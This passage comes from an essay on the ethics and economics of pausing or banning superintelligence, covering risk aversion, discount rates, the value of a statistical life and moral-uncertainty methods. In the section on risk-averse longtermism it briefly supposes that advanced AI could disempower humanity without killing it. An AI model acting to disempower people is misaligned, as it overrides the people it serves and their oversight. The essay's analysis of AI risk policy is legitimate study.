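His argument is relevant to a ban because superintelligence could make both the best and the worst futures far larger. Suppose that building it has a 10% chance of a wonderful future worth 1, a 5% chance of an equally terrible one worth −1, and an 85% chance of extinction, worth 0. The average is 0.05, which is better than a ban that is certain to be worth 0.01. For a risk-averse person with k = 1.5, building is worth about −0.04, so the ban is better. But if the chance of the wonderful future is 50%, building is worth about 0.28 to the same person, far more than the ban. Pettigrew reaches his result by assuming that both the wonderful and the terrible future are extremely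 unlikely. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably go well can be moderately risk-averse, worry about astronomical suffering, and still reject a permanent ban.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object to each step of the argument. They see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, unless we are their elected representatives or legal proxies. If most of us feel that the hikers' leader should turn back, they think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains this more naturally, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. Attitudes to risk explain it less well, because you do nothing wrong if you give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if she turns out to be cautious.

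Deferring to future people's attitudes may also be impossible, because our choices affect what those attitudes are. Suppose that a quiet life under a ban makes people restless and fond of risk, while life among superintelligent machines makes them cautious. Then the people who exist after a ban would have wanted us to gamble on superintelligence, and those who exist after we build it would have wanted the ban, so neither choice would follow the attitudes of the people it leads to.

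Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that working for extinction is a poor way to avoid a miserable future. It would be better to work directly against permanent tyranny, factory farming and war. Since people are unlikely to give up having children, anyone who wanted to hasten extinction would probably have to use violent or dangerous means, such as rushing the development of advanced AI. That AI might disempower humanity without killing it, which is one way a miserable future could come about. A risk-averse longtermist therefore has a better case for restricting superintelligence than for hurrying it in the hope that it causes extinction. She also has to consider whether the government that enforces a permanent ban might become a permanent tyranny.

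Buchak's theory can even count against keeping options open. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets whose civilizations have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias and will otherwise both become utopias. The people on one planet are moderately risk-averse and have decided to end their own civilization. They can do it now, or they can wait and have a 50% chance of getting technology that would let them prevent civilization on the other planet too. When k is 2, waiting is worth −15.5 and acting now is worth −2, although waiting only adds an option they would want to use. A longtermist who weights risks this way can't assume that a pause is better just because it leaves more choices open.

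### One shared risk or many separate ones

A 10% chance that everybody dies and the certain death of a random 10% of people both mean 800 million expected deaths. Each person faces the same 10% risk, so Jones treats the two outcomes as equivalent. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that society might accept less risk from AI if it treated them differently.

Risk weighting can explain the feeling if we apply it to the total number of survivors. When k is 1.5, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of about 15% of people. A presentist who reasons this way would accept the separate deaths of up to 97% of people in exchange for the survivors' 1,400 years of life, but would accept at most a 91% risk of everyone dying together. If she applied the weighting to each person's own prospects instead, her limit would be 91% in both cases.

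Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe two plausible ideas of impartiality that lead to these different conclusions. According to the first, two policies are equally good if they give people the same pattern of individual prospects, so shared and separate risks are equally bad. According to the second, two policies are equally good if they have the same chances of producing the same patterns of outcomes. The second idea allows the two risks to be treated differently, because the shared risk might leave nobody alive, while the separate risks leave 90% of people alive. But it can conflict with choosing whatever is better for everyone, if cautious preferences reflect people's real interests. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh construct two policies that have the same chances of producing the same patterns of benefits, even though two risk-averse people would both prefer the same one. They suggest that such preferences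 are reasonable but don't show what is best for the people who have them. If so, a government may be justified in taking a gamble that many of its citizens would refuse for themselves.

Much of the horror at a shared risk may come from the prospect of leaving no survivors, rather than from the risk itself. If 10% of people die, the rest can mourn them, raise their children and carry on what they cared about. We can set this difference aside by imagining that everyone is already infertile, so humanity will end within a century or so anyway. A 10% risk of everyone dying tonight then seems closer in badness to the certain death of 10%. Some people might even prefer the shared risk, because families would live or die together and nobody would be left to grieve. A presentist who gives no weight to later generations therefore has only a weak reason to treat an AI catastrophe as worse than the same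 expected number of separate deaths.

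## What a government cost-benefit analysis would count

Government economists usually treat a risk shared by many people as equivalent to many separate risks with the same expected number of deaths. They estimate how many deaths a policy will cause or prevent, multiply by a price per death, and add the result to the policy's other costs and benefits. They can do this without a theory of population ethics, but their rules partly settle the questions that divide presentists from longtermists.

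### Whose lives count, and at what price

An analyst first decides whose gains and losses to include, which economists call standing. US agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the 2003 version, analysts should focus on citizens and residents of the United States and report effects on other countries separately. OMB's 2023 revision explained when agencies could consider global effects, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version.

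Standing, meaning whose costs and benefits count, matters when one country endangers the rest. Suppose an American project would earn Americans $50 trillion but add one percentage point to the risk of human extinction. At $13 million per death, the added risk would cost Americans about $44 trillion, so the project would pass if only Americans counted. If the analysis valued every death in the world at the same amount, the cost would be about $1,040 trillion and the project would fail.

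The price is called the value of a statistical life, and US departments use figures of around $13 million. Economists derive it mainly from how much money people accept for taking small risks. If 100,000 workers each accept an extra $130 a year for jobs that add a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death, together they receive $13 million a year, and on average one more of them dies each year. The figure is a price for small reductions in risk, not the amount a particular person would accept in exchange for dying.

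### Discounting in Washington and London

Analysts then discount later benefits. According to American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, the 2003 circular uses a 3% rate, which reflects how society trades present consumption against future consumption, and a 7% rate, which is the average pre-tax return on private investment. The 7% rate makes most sense when a policy takes money that companies would otherwise have invested. It is harder to justify for deaths, because lives can't be invested to earn a return. The 2023 revision replaced both with a lower main rate. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes how OMB raised that rate from 1.7% in the draft to 2% in the final version. Cordes (2026), one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, supported a revision with some reservations in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

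Britain's finance ministry sets out its method in the Green Book, its guide to judging public projects. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) built up a standard rate of 3.5% from three parts:

- 0.5% for impatience, the preference for having benefits sooner
- 1% for catastrophes and other risks that analysts leave out of their estimates
- 2% because people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will be worth less to them

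An extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer, so for health the guidance dropped the part of the discount rate that reflects rising incomes and used a rate of 1.5%.

In November 2026 the government lowered the standard discount rate to 3% after a review by the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom (University of York, 2026). Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) also proposed abolishing the separate rate for health. Analysts would instead convert each year's health effects into money and discount them like everything else. Freeman and Groom said that if the value of health rose by about 2% a year, the results would be close to those under the old rules.

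### A rough American sum

The United States has about 340 million people, of whom about 3.1 million die each year. At $13 million per death, one percentage point of extinction risk costs

0.01 × 340 million × $13 million ≈ $44 trillion,

which is more than the country produces in a year. A year of ordinary deaths costs

3.1 million × $13 million ≈ $40 trillion.

If superintelligence would end all deaths, delaying it by a year would therefore do about as much harm as raising extinction risk by 0.9 percentage points. The "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about two percentage points.

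For a permanent ban, we add up the cost of the deaths in every future year, discounted to the present. At a 3% discount rate, the total is $40 trillion ÷ 0.03, or about $1,340 trillion. The immediate death of all 340 million Americans would cost about $4,420 trillion. The break-even risk is therefore $1,340 trillion ÷ $4,420 trillion, or 30%. At a 7% discount rate, it is 13%.

The dollar value placed on a life cancels out because it multiplies the deaths on both sides. Whether an analyst uses $5 million or $50 million, the break-even risk is the yearly death rate, 0.91%, divided by the discount rate. Whose lives the analysis counts also matters less here. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk would be 26% with the world's death rate of roughly 0.8% a year, compared with about 30% with the 0.91% rate.

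The next table shows how high today's risk must be for a halt to be better than building superintelligence now, assuming the halt removes all the risk. Each discount rate stays constant, although British rates fall after 30 years.

| Length of halt | 7% (US, 2003 rules) | 3% (US, 2003 rules; UK standard rate) | 2% (US, 2023 rules) | 1.5% (UK health rate, February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
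| 50 years | 13% | 23% | 29% | 32% |
| Permanent ban | **13%** | **30%** | 46% | 61% |

The choice of discount rate hardly matters for a ten-year pause. It matters much more for a permanent ban, where the US government's change of rules alone moved the answer from 46% to either 30% or 13%. At a 7% discount rate, a 50-year halt gives practically the same result as a permanent one, because deaths after 2076 count for so little.

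The method oddly counts extinction as preventing people's later deaths, because nobody dies after it. If we count prevented deaths only when superintelligence succeeds, the break-even risk falls from 30% to 23% at a 3% discount rate, and from 13% to about 12% at 7%.

### What is wrong with the sum

The assumption that superintelligence would end all deaths is extreme, and the break-even risk is proportional to the share of deaths it would prevent. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths. If superintelligence only cured cancer, the break-even risk at a 3% discount rate would be about 6%, and even this overstates the benefit, because the people it saved would later die of something else. If it prevented one death in ten, the break-even risk would be 3%, and an 11-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one percentage point.

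The sum also counts a death at 85 the same as a death at 5. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would kill people of every age. Suppose that people who die this year would otherwise have lived another 12 years on average, compared with 40 for the average American. If analysts priced years of life instead of deaths, a year's delay would be as bad as 0.27 percentage points of extinction risk, not 0.9. But this assumes that the people superintelligence saved would live only to a normal age. If it stopped ageing, each of them would gain far more than 12 years, and Bostrom's argument would apply again.

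A larger problem is that the price is estimated from tiny risks. Applied to large ones, it implies that an American would accept $1.3 million for a 10% chance of dying at once, which many people would refuse. It also implies that Americans together would pay $4,420 trillion to avoid certain death, nearly 150 times what the country produces in a year. People can't pay more than they have, but they can refuse any payment to accept a large risk. The amount people would pay to avoid a risk is close to the amount they would demand to accept it when the risk is small, but the two are very far apart when the risk is large.

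The right measure depends on who is entitled to what. If people have a right not to have their lives gambled with, analysts should ask what payment people would accept to bear the risk, and that payment rises steeply as the risk grows. If each unit of a large risk counted twice as much as a unit of the ordinary yearly risk of death, the break-even risk at 3% would halve to 15%. The disagreement over entitlement is the same as the one over consent, and economists cannot resolve it by studying wages.

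Counting economic growth, by contrast, would raise the break-even risk, because the calculation so far includes only the deaths superintelligence would prevent. If success also doubled US output forever, adding about $30 trillion a year, the break-even risk would rise from 30% to 43% at a 3% discount rate, and from 13% to 21% at a 7% rate. These figures treat every extra dollar as equally valuable, but Jones suggests in an earlier paper on growth and extinction that extra dollars are worth much less as people get richer.

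Freeman and Groom would probably not use this calculation. For "transformational" projects, which could change the growth rate of the whole economy, they recommend directly studying how people's welfare would change, because no standard discount rate suits them. Superintelligence is plainly such a project. The calculation is still useful because it shows what follows from the prices and rates that governments apply to roads, medicines and air pollution.

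### Later generations in the official rules

The 2003 US circular lets analysts add a calculation with a lower but positive discount rate when a policy has important effects on later generations. British rates are lower for effects further in the future. The table shows how much a future benefit counts compared with the same benefit today.

| Rule | In 30 years | In 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 7% | 13% | 0.02% |
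| US, 3% | 41% | 2.5% |
| UK standard rate, February 2026 | 36% | 2.7% |
| UK health rate, February 2026 | 64% | **21%** |
| Freeman and Groom's standard rate | 41% | 4.5% |
| Freeman and Groom's "social insurance" rate | 64% | **28%** |

The last row is for projects that do the most good when things go very badly, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing large terrorist attacks. Freeman and Groom would discount these at 1.5% for the first 30 years and at lower rates afterwards. A ban looks like one of these projects, because people would give up the benefits of superintelligence going well in return for protection from a disaster. An analyst might therefore discount the ban's benefits at a lower rate than its costs, which would favour the ban. But the reason for the lower rate is that a pound is worth more to people who have become poor, and this doesn't apply to extinction because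 nobody would be left to spend the pound.

For any project that lasts more than 50 years, British analysts have also had to do a second calculation without the 0.5% for impatience. HM Treasury takes its reason from Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change, which argued that impatience cannot justify large and irreversible transfers of wealth from future people to present ones. Launching a dangerous superintelligence to benefit people now alive would be a transfer of this kind, because future people would bear the risk. Even without impatience, a benefit 300 years away counts for only 0.35% of the same benefit today. Freeman and Groom want to drop the second calculation and have analysts show the undiscounted benefits for each period, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

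The British discount rate includes an allowance of 1% a year for catastrophes. If this were purely a risk of extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century. An analyst who includes the danger from AI in her estimates and then discounts at this rate counts the danger twice. Freeman and Groom say that the 1% mixed existential risk, individual deaths and obsolete projects in unknown proportions. They would keep the number but redefine it as an allowance for how far a project's benefits rise and fall with the economy.

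Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find a more general difficulty. A selfish person discounts the future by her own yearly risk of death plus the yearly risk of human extinction, since either would stop her from enjoying it. Someone who cares about her descendants can partly disregard her own death, because her children will live on. If births exactly replace deaths in her family, she discounts the future only by the risk of extinction, which having more children doesn't reduce. People who come to believe extinction is more likely should therefore care less about the future, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that they have less incentive to prevent extinction.

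That conclusion holds only for small improvements. Suppose people discount by 1.5% a year for other reasons, and a policy cuts the yearly extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the risk starts at 0.1%, the policy eliminates it and is worth about 4.2 years of present welfare. If the risk starts at 1%, the same cut is worth only 1.7 years, because something else will probably destroy humanity fairly soon. But removing the whole 1% would be worth nearly 27 years. A government therefore has more reason to pay for a ban if it thinks AI is nearly all of the danger than if it thinks AI is only one of many serious dangers.

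### Between presentism and longtermism

The official sum matches neither view. It includes deaths in every future year, and a presentist would leave out most of the people who will die more than a century from now, because they have not yet been born. At 3.1 million deaths a year, it would take about 110 years for as many Americans to die as are alive now. Stopping the sum there lowers the break-even risk at a 3% discount rate only from 30% to 29%.

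The calculation leaves out people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. A longtermist would object to this omission more than to anything else, but including those people changes the result little. About 3.6 million Americans are born each year. If each lost birth cost as much as a death, extinction would cost another $1,560 trillion at a 3% discount rate, and the break-even risk would fall from 30% to 22%. The discount rate explains much more of the gap between the official answer and the longtermist's than the exclusion of future people does.

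| Method | Delay worth accepting to lower the risk by one point | Break-even risk of a permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| Official sum, 3% | 1.1 years | **30%** |
| Presentism, no discounting | 6 months, if the risk is now 20% | 97% |
| Presentism, 3% | | 44% |
| Total view, ban worth 1% of success | 100 years or more | 99% |

The government cost-benefit analysis is the least favourable to building superintelligence, even though it assumes that success would end death. Its figure is lower than discounted presentism's partly because Bostrom's model uses a yearly death rate of 2.5%, almost three times the actual American rate. The government analysis also puts the same price on every death, while Bostrom's model counts the discounted years of life lost.

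### How much to spend on preventing catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley applied ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes. They argued that longtermists who want governments to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters do not need to appeal to the far future. Cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more than governments do, and they thought a policy based on it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. A government that fully followed the longtermist argument would impose enormous sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it.

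They considered a package of measures costing less than $400 billion, which they expected to lower existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. At the prices used above, that reduction is worth about $4.4 trillion to Americans alone, 11 times the cost. The package would still be worthwhile if it worked only a tenth as well as expected.

Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. He also pointed to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high. Jones found that spending at least 1% of output each year, or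 about $300 billion, can be justified even without counting the welfare of future generations.

Both papers concern spending money to make AI safer, and neither supports a permanent ban. If superintelligence would end death, delaying it by less than four days would lose as much value as the whole $400 billion package costs. Someone who accepts the official valuations should therefore fund a great deal of safety research before she considers a ban, unless she thinks the research will fail or expects much less from superintelligence.

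### Do governments act on person-affecting views?

Bostrom defended his choice of a person-affecting model partly because, he argued, governments already come close to using one. He did not claim that governments follow any moral theory consistently, but he noted that voters care relatively little even about living people abroad. Toby Ord and others had tried to bring more concern for future generations into British policy, with what Bostrom called very limited success.

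His critic, who had cited climate policy and nuclear waste, replied that governments neglect the distant future because they can't predict it, and that this problem doesn't arise with extinction. If that is right, governments that plan only a few years ahead could still care a great deal about whether humanity survives.

The written rules are evidence against Bostrom's description. Only 0.5 percentage points of the old 3.5% British discount rate were for impatience. Discounting for impatience alone would give people a century from now about 61% as much weight as people today, whereas a presentist would give almost all of them none. Under the rules, analysts also ignore the non-identity problem, since they count a new railway's benefits to passengers in 2100 without asking whether those passengers would have existed if it hadn't been built. A necessitarian would have to leave most of them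 out.

But the rules don't support the critic either. They explain how to compare benefits to later people, on the assumption that there will be such people, and set no monetary value on the loss if nobody is ever born again.

Government spending is also weak evidence for a person-affecting view. If Shulman and Thornley are right, governments spend too little on catastrophes even by the standard of their living citizens' interests, so their neglect does not show that those interests guide them. Growiec and Prettner offer two other explanations for this neglect: people dismiss a disaster as speculative if it has never happened, and those who take it seriously become more impatient.

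Governments can also protect future generations because living citizens want them to. Shulman and Thornley would let a government spend somewhat more on humanity's long-term survival if its citizens were willing to pay for it. If each American paid $100 a year, the government would raise about $340 billion over a decade, most of the cost of the package they proposed. A presentist can accept this spending because it satisfies people alive now. She would then have to count the same concern in her analysis of superintelligence, which can lower the break-even risk a great deal, as in the earlier figures for people who value humanity's survival.

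## Deciding when both views carry some weight

Someone who would pay to protect future generations, but also wants medicine to advance in time to save her parents, probably holds neither view in its pure form. Bostrom originally planned to study the timing of superintelligence from the impersonal perspective too, but left that for later work, which he said might never get done. He suggested that the person-affecting stance might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly whose members represent the moral theories a person finds plausible. To combine the two views, we need to know how each ranks the options and how much each ranking should count.

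### How each view ranks four options

Suppose a system capable of becoming superintelligent is ready, and launching it today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. On the research schedule in Bostrom's scenario, a 1.3-year pause cuts the risk to about 10%, and a 100-year pause cuts it to about 1%. As in the earlier longtermist example, the 100-year pause has a 2% chance of ending in some other disaster and a 5% chance of becoming permanent, and a permanent pause is worth 1% as much as a success.

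| Option | Risk at launch | Total view (success = 1) | Presentism (expected years left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 20% | 0.80 | 1,120 |
| Short late pause | 10% | 0.90 | **1,220** |
| Century's pause | 1% | **0.92** | 41 |
| Permanent ban | no launch | 0.01 | 40 |

On both views, the short pause is better than launching now, and the permanent ban is the worst option. The views differ on the century-long pause, which is the best of the four options for a longtermist but, for a presentist, adds only one year of life expectancy compared with a permanent ban. Waiting a century instead of 1.3 years lowers the life expectancy of each person alive today by nearly 1,200 years and raises the expected value of the future by two percentage points.

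Even that gain depends on a low chance that the century-long pause never ends. If that chance is above about 7%, the longtermist also prefers the short pause, and the two views agree on the best option.

The ban ranks last because we assumed that f is small and that tool AI extends life only a little. The next table shows the results of dropping each assumption in turn.

| Changed assumption | Launch now | Short late pause | Century's pause | Permanent ban |
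|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, if a ban is worth 81% of success | 0.80 | 0.90 | **0.96** | 0.81 |
| Presentism, if tool AI has a 90% chance of providing the long life soon | 1,120 | 1,220 | 1,250 | **1,260** |

If only f is larger than we assumed, a longtermist finds a ban slightly better than launching now, but people alive today still lose nearly everything under a ban. If only tool AI does better than we assumed, the two views clash over the permanent ban instead, which the presentist ranks first and the longtermist last. If both are true, there is hardly any conflict, because the century's pause is best for the longtermist and within about ten years of the best for the presentist.

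For a presentist, the ban beats the short pause only if tool AI has more than about an 87% chance of providing the long life.

### Maximizing expected moral value

One simple rule is to follow whichever view seems more likely to be true. But someone 51% sure of the total view would then choose the century-long pause, however much people alive today stood to lose. A more popular method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, we multiply its value on each view by our credence in that view, then add the results to get its expected moral value.

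Weighing the two views together requires a common unit. A natural choice is a year of life for someone alive today. We can count that year equally on both views, since they disagree only about whether other people's years count as well.

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, showed that the total view then tends to determine the choice even at low credence. In one of their examples, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century. People alive today can lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 if they give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being. The sacrifice is equivalent to seven million lives and saves 700 million future lives on average, so the net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. Anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about a hundredth of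 their credence in person-affecting views should favour the sacrifice.

In another example, people accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century in order to settle 100,000 planets, which makes the ratio 100 million to one.

As the number of possible future people grows, the stakes on the total view grow without limit, while the stakes on presentism stay the same. So if the number is large enough, the total view determines the verdict for anyone who gives it any credence above zero. Greaves and Ord call this "overpowering" and show that the total view also overpowers several other views, including the view that only average well-being matters.

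The short pause gives today's eight billion people about 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> more years of life than the century's pause. On Bostrom's lower estimate from 2003, biological people in our supercluster could live 10<sup>32</sup> years in total, so raising the chance of that future by two percentage points is worth 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> years. Someone who gives the total view a one-in-a-billion chance of being right should therefore choose the century's pause. With the much smaller future of 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> years of life in Greaves and Ord's extinction example, she should choose it if her credence in the total view is above about 7%.

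When f is small, the same method counts heavily against a permanent ban. Suppose the risk is 60% and will never fall. A presentist with a 3% discount rate would want a ban, but adding even a little credence in the total view would make building superintelligence the better choice.

### Objections to letting the larger stakes win

Many people will suspect something has gone wrong if a theory they almost completely reject determines what they should do. Greaves and Ord discuss Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed man asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with any finite amount of happiness you name. However little you believe him, you can name an amount so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

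Greaves and Ord reply that such cases discredit the method only when the probabilities are tiny. Insuring a house is sensible even if the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%, and they think an honest enquirer should give the total view and its close relatives a credence of at least about 1%. This answers the comparison with the mugger well, but it is less reassuring for someone who is 99% sure of presentism and would still have to act as though she rejected it. They accept that a person could reasonably abandon the method for this reason, though she would then need another one.

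Overpowering can also count against a larger future. On critical-level views, adding a person improves the world only if her well-being is above some positive level. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical-level view should act as if she had 50% credence in a single view with a critical level one-fifth as high. If most future lives would fall below this lower level, a larger future is worse, and the method could recommend accepting a risk of extinction.

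Greaves and Ord doubt that any other serious theory could avoid being overpowered. A view on which only suffering matters seems to be an exception, because the amount of suffering at stake can also grow without limit. Someone who gives that view some credence can't assume the total view will determine what she should do.

The common unit is open to challenge too. Suppose population A has four people with an average well-being of 50, and population B has 16 people with an average of 25. The totals are 200 and 400. With equal credence in the average and total views, B comes out ahead by

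½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5.

But we could multiply every number on the average view by a million without changing how that view ranks any options, and A would then win easily.

### Giving each view an equal say

Another approach rescales the views before weighing them, so that neither wins just because its numbers are larger. The simplest version scores the best available option on each view as 1 and the worst as 0.

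| Option | Total view | Presentism | Average, with equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Short late pause | 0.98 | 1 | **0.99** |
| Century's pause | 1 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The short pause wins unless someone is more than about 98% sure of the total view. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has a chapter on "variance voting", which instead gives the values on each view the same spread. This method gives almost the same threshold for these four options.

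Rescaling prevents the total view from overpowering presentism, but the result depends on which options we include. The permanent ban ranks last on both views, so nobody would choose it. Yet removing it makes the remaining differences on the total view larger after rescaling, and the threshold drops from 98% to about 86%.

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) suggest using only options that no alternative beats on every view. That leaves the short pause and the century's pause. With only two options, the difference between them becomes the same size on both views, so the threshold is 50%. The century's pause then wins whenever the total view is the more likely view, however large the loss to people alive today. It is hard to see why any one of these thresholds should be right.

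### Bargaining in a moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) proposed the parliamentary model as a metaphor that seemed "to get things roughly right". Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to our credence in it, who can trade votes and propose new options. The delegates bargain believing that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so a very unpopular one can't win by luck.

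Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a formula from the economics of bargaining. Let p be our credence in the total view. Let T and P be an option's values on the total view and presentism, and let T<sub>0</sub> and P<sub>0</sub> be the values if the talks fail. The best agreement maximizes

(T − T<sub>0</sub>)<sup>p</sup> × (P − P<sub>0</sub>)<sup>1−p</sup>.

An option qualifies only if it is at least as good as failure on both views. The formula doesn't need a common unit, because changing either view's units doesn't change which option wins.

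The result depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. If companies would then launch immediately, the formula selects the short pause, because it is the only one of the other three options that is better than failure for both sides. If failure would instead be as bad for each side as whichever it likes less, the short pause or the century's pause, then with equal credence the formula selects a coin toss between the two pauses. Few people torn between the two views would be happy to let a coin decide whether eight billion people wait a century.

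The delegates could do better by proposing a pause of intermediate length. On the same research schedule, a ten-year pause would cut the risk to about 7.5%. If it carried a tenth of the other dangers of a century-long pause, it would be worth about 0.92 to a longtermist, about the same as the century-long pause. People alive today could expect about 1,020 years of life, compared with 41 under the century-long pause. If failure to agree still gave each side the worse of its two results, the ten-year pause would win at any credence in the total view from about 20% to 80%.

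Agreement is also easier when the delegates settle several issues together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. The donation matters far more on one of her two theories, and the killing matters far more on the other. If she bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin both times. If she combines them, she can fund the work on extinction and refuse to kill, which is nearly the best outcome by the standards of each theory. Similarly, longtermist delegates could support generous funding for longevity medicine, and person-affecting delegates could accept a longer pause in return, because people who live longer lose less by waiting.

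*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) considers a version of bargaining in which each theory gets a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in it. This would suit a donor, who could split her money between AI safety and longevity research. It helps governments less, because they can't launch superintelligence for some people and not others.

Jenny's case also shows a weakness of bargaining, since the right choice shouldn't depend on whether she considers her decisions separately or together. Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament could settle every decision a person will ever face in one session, but this would be far too complicated to be practical. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of the expected-value method is better than bargaining.

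### When consent or rights come first

These methods combine two views about which outcomes are better. They leave open whether we may bring about the best outcome by any means, and Greaves and Ord explicitly allow for moral rules that limit how we pursue it. If people have a right not to face a serious risk of death without collective consent, a company may not launch superintelligence without that consent, now or after a short pause, even if both views favour the launch. The same principle could rule out a century's pause imposed against the wishes of most of those who would die waiting.

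Someone who is unsure whether such a right exists can give it delegates in a parliament. A 10% credence in the right would give it ten of 100 delegates. Those delegates might agree to a short pause if a worldwide vote were held before the launch. If the vote took six months, people alive today would lose only about 1% of their expected years in Bostrom's model, so presentist delegates could accept that condition.

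Presentist delegates would worry more about losing the vote, since voters may not choose whatever maximizes their life expectancy. Häggström, for example, is 58 and has less time to wait than most people, yet he finds the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The delegates would therefore want a guarantee of another vote within a few years, because a refusal with no date for a second vote could last the rest of their lives.
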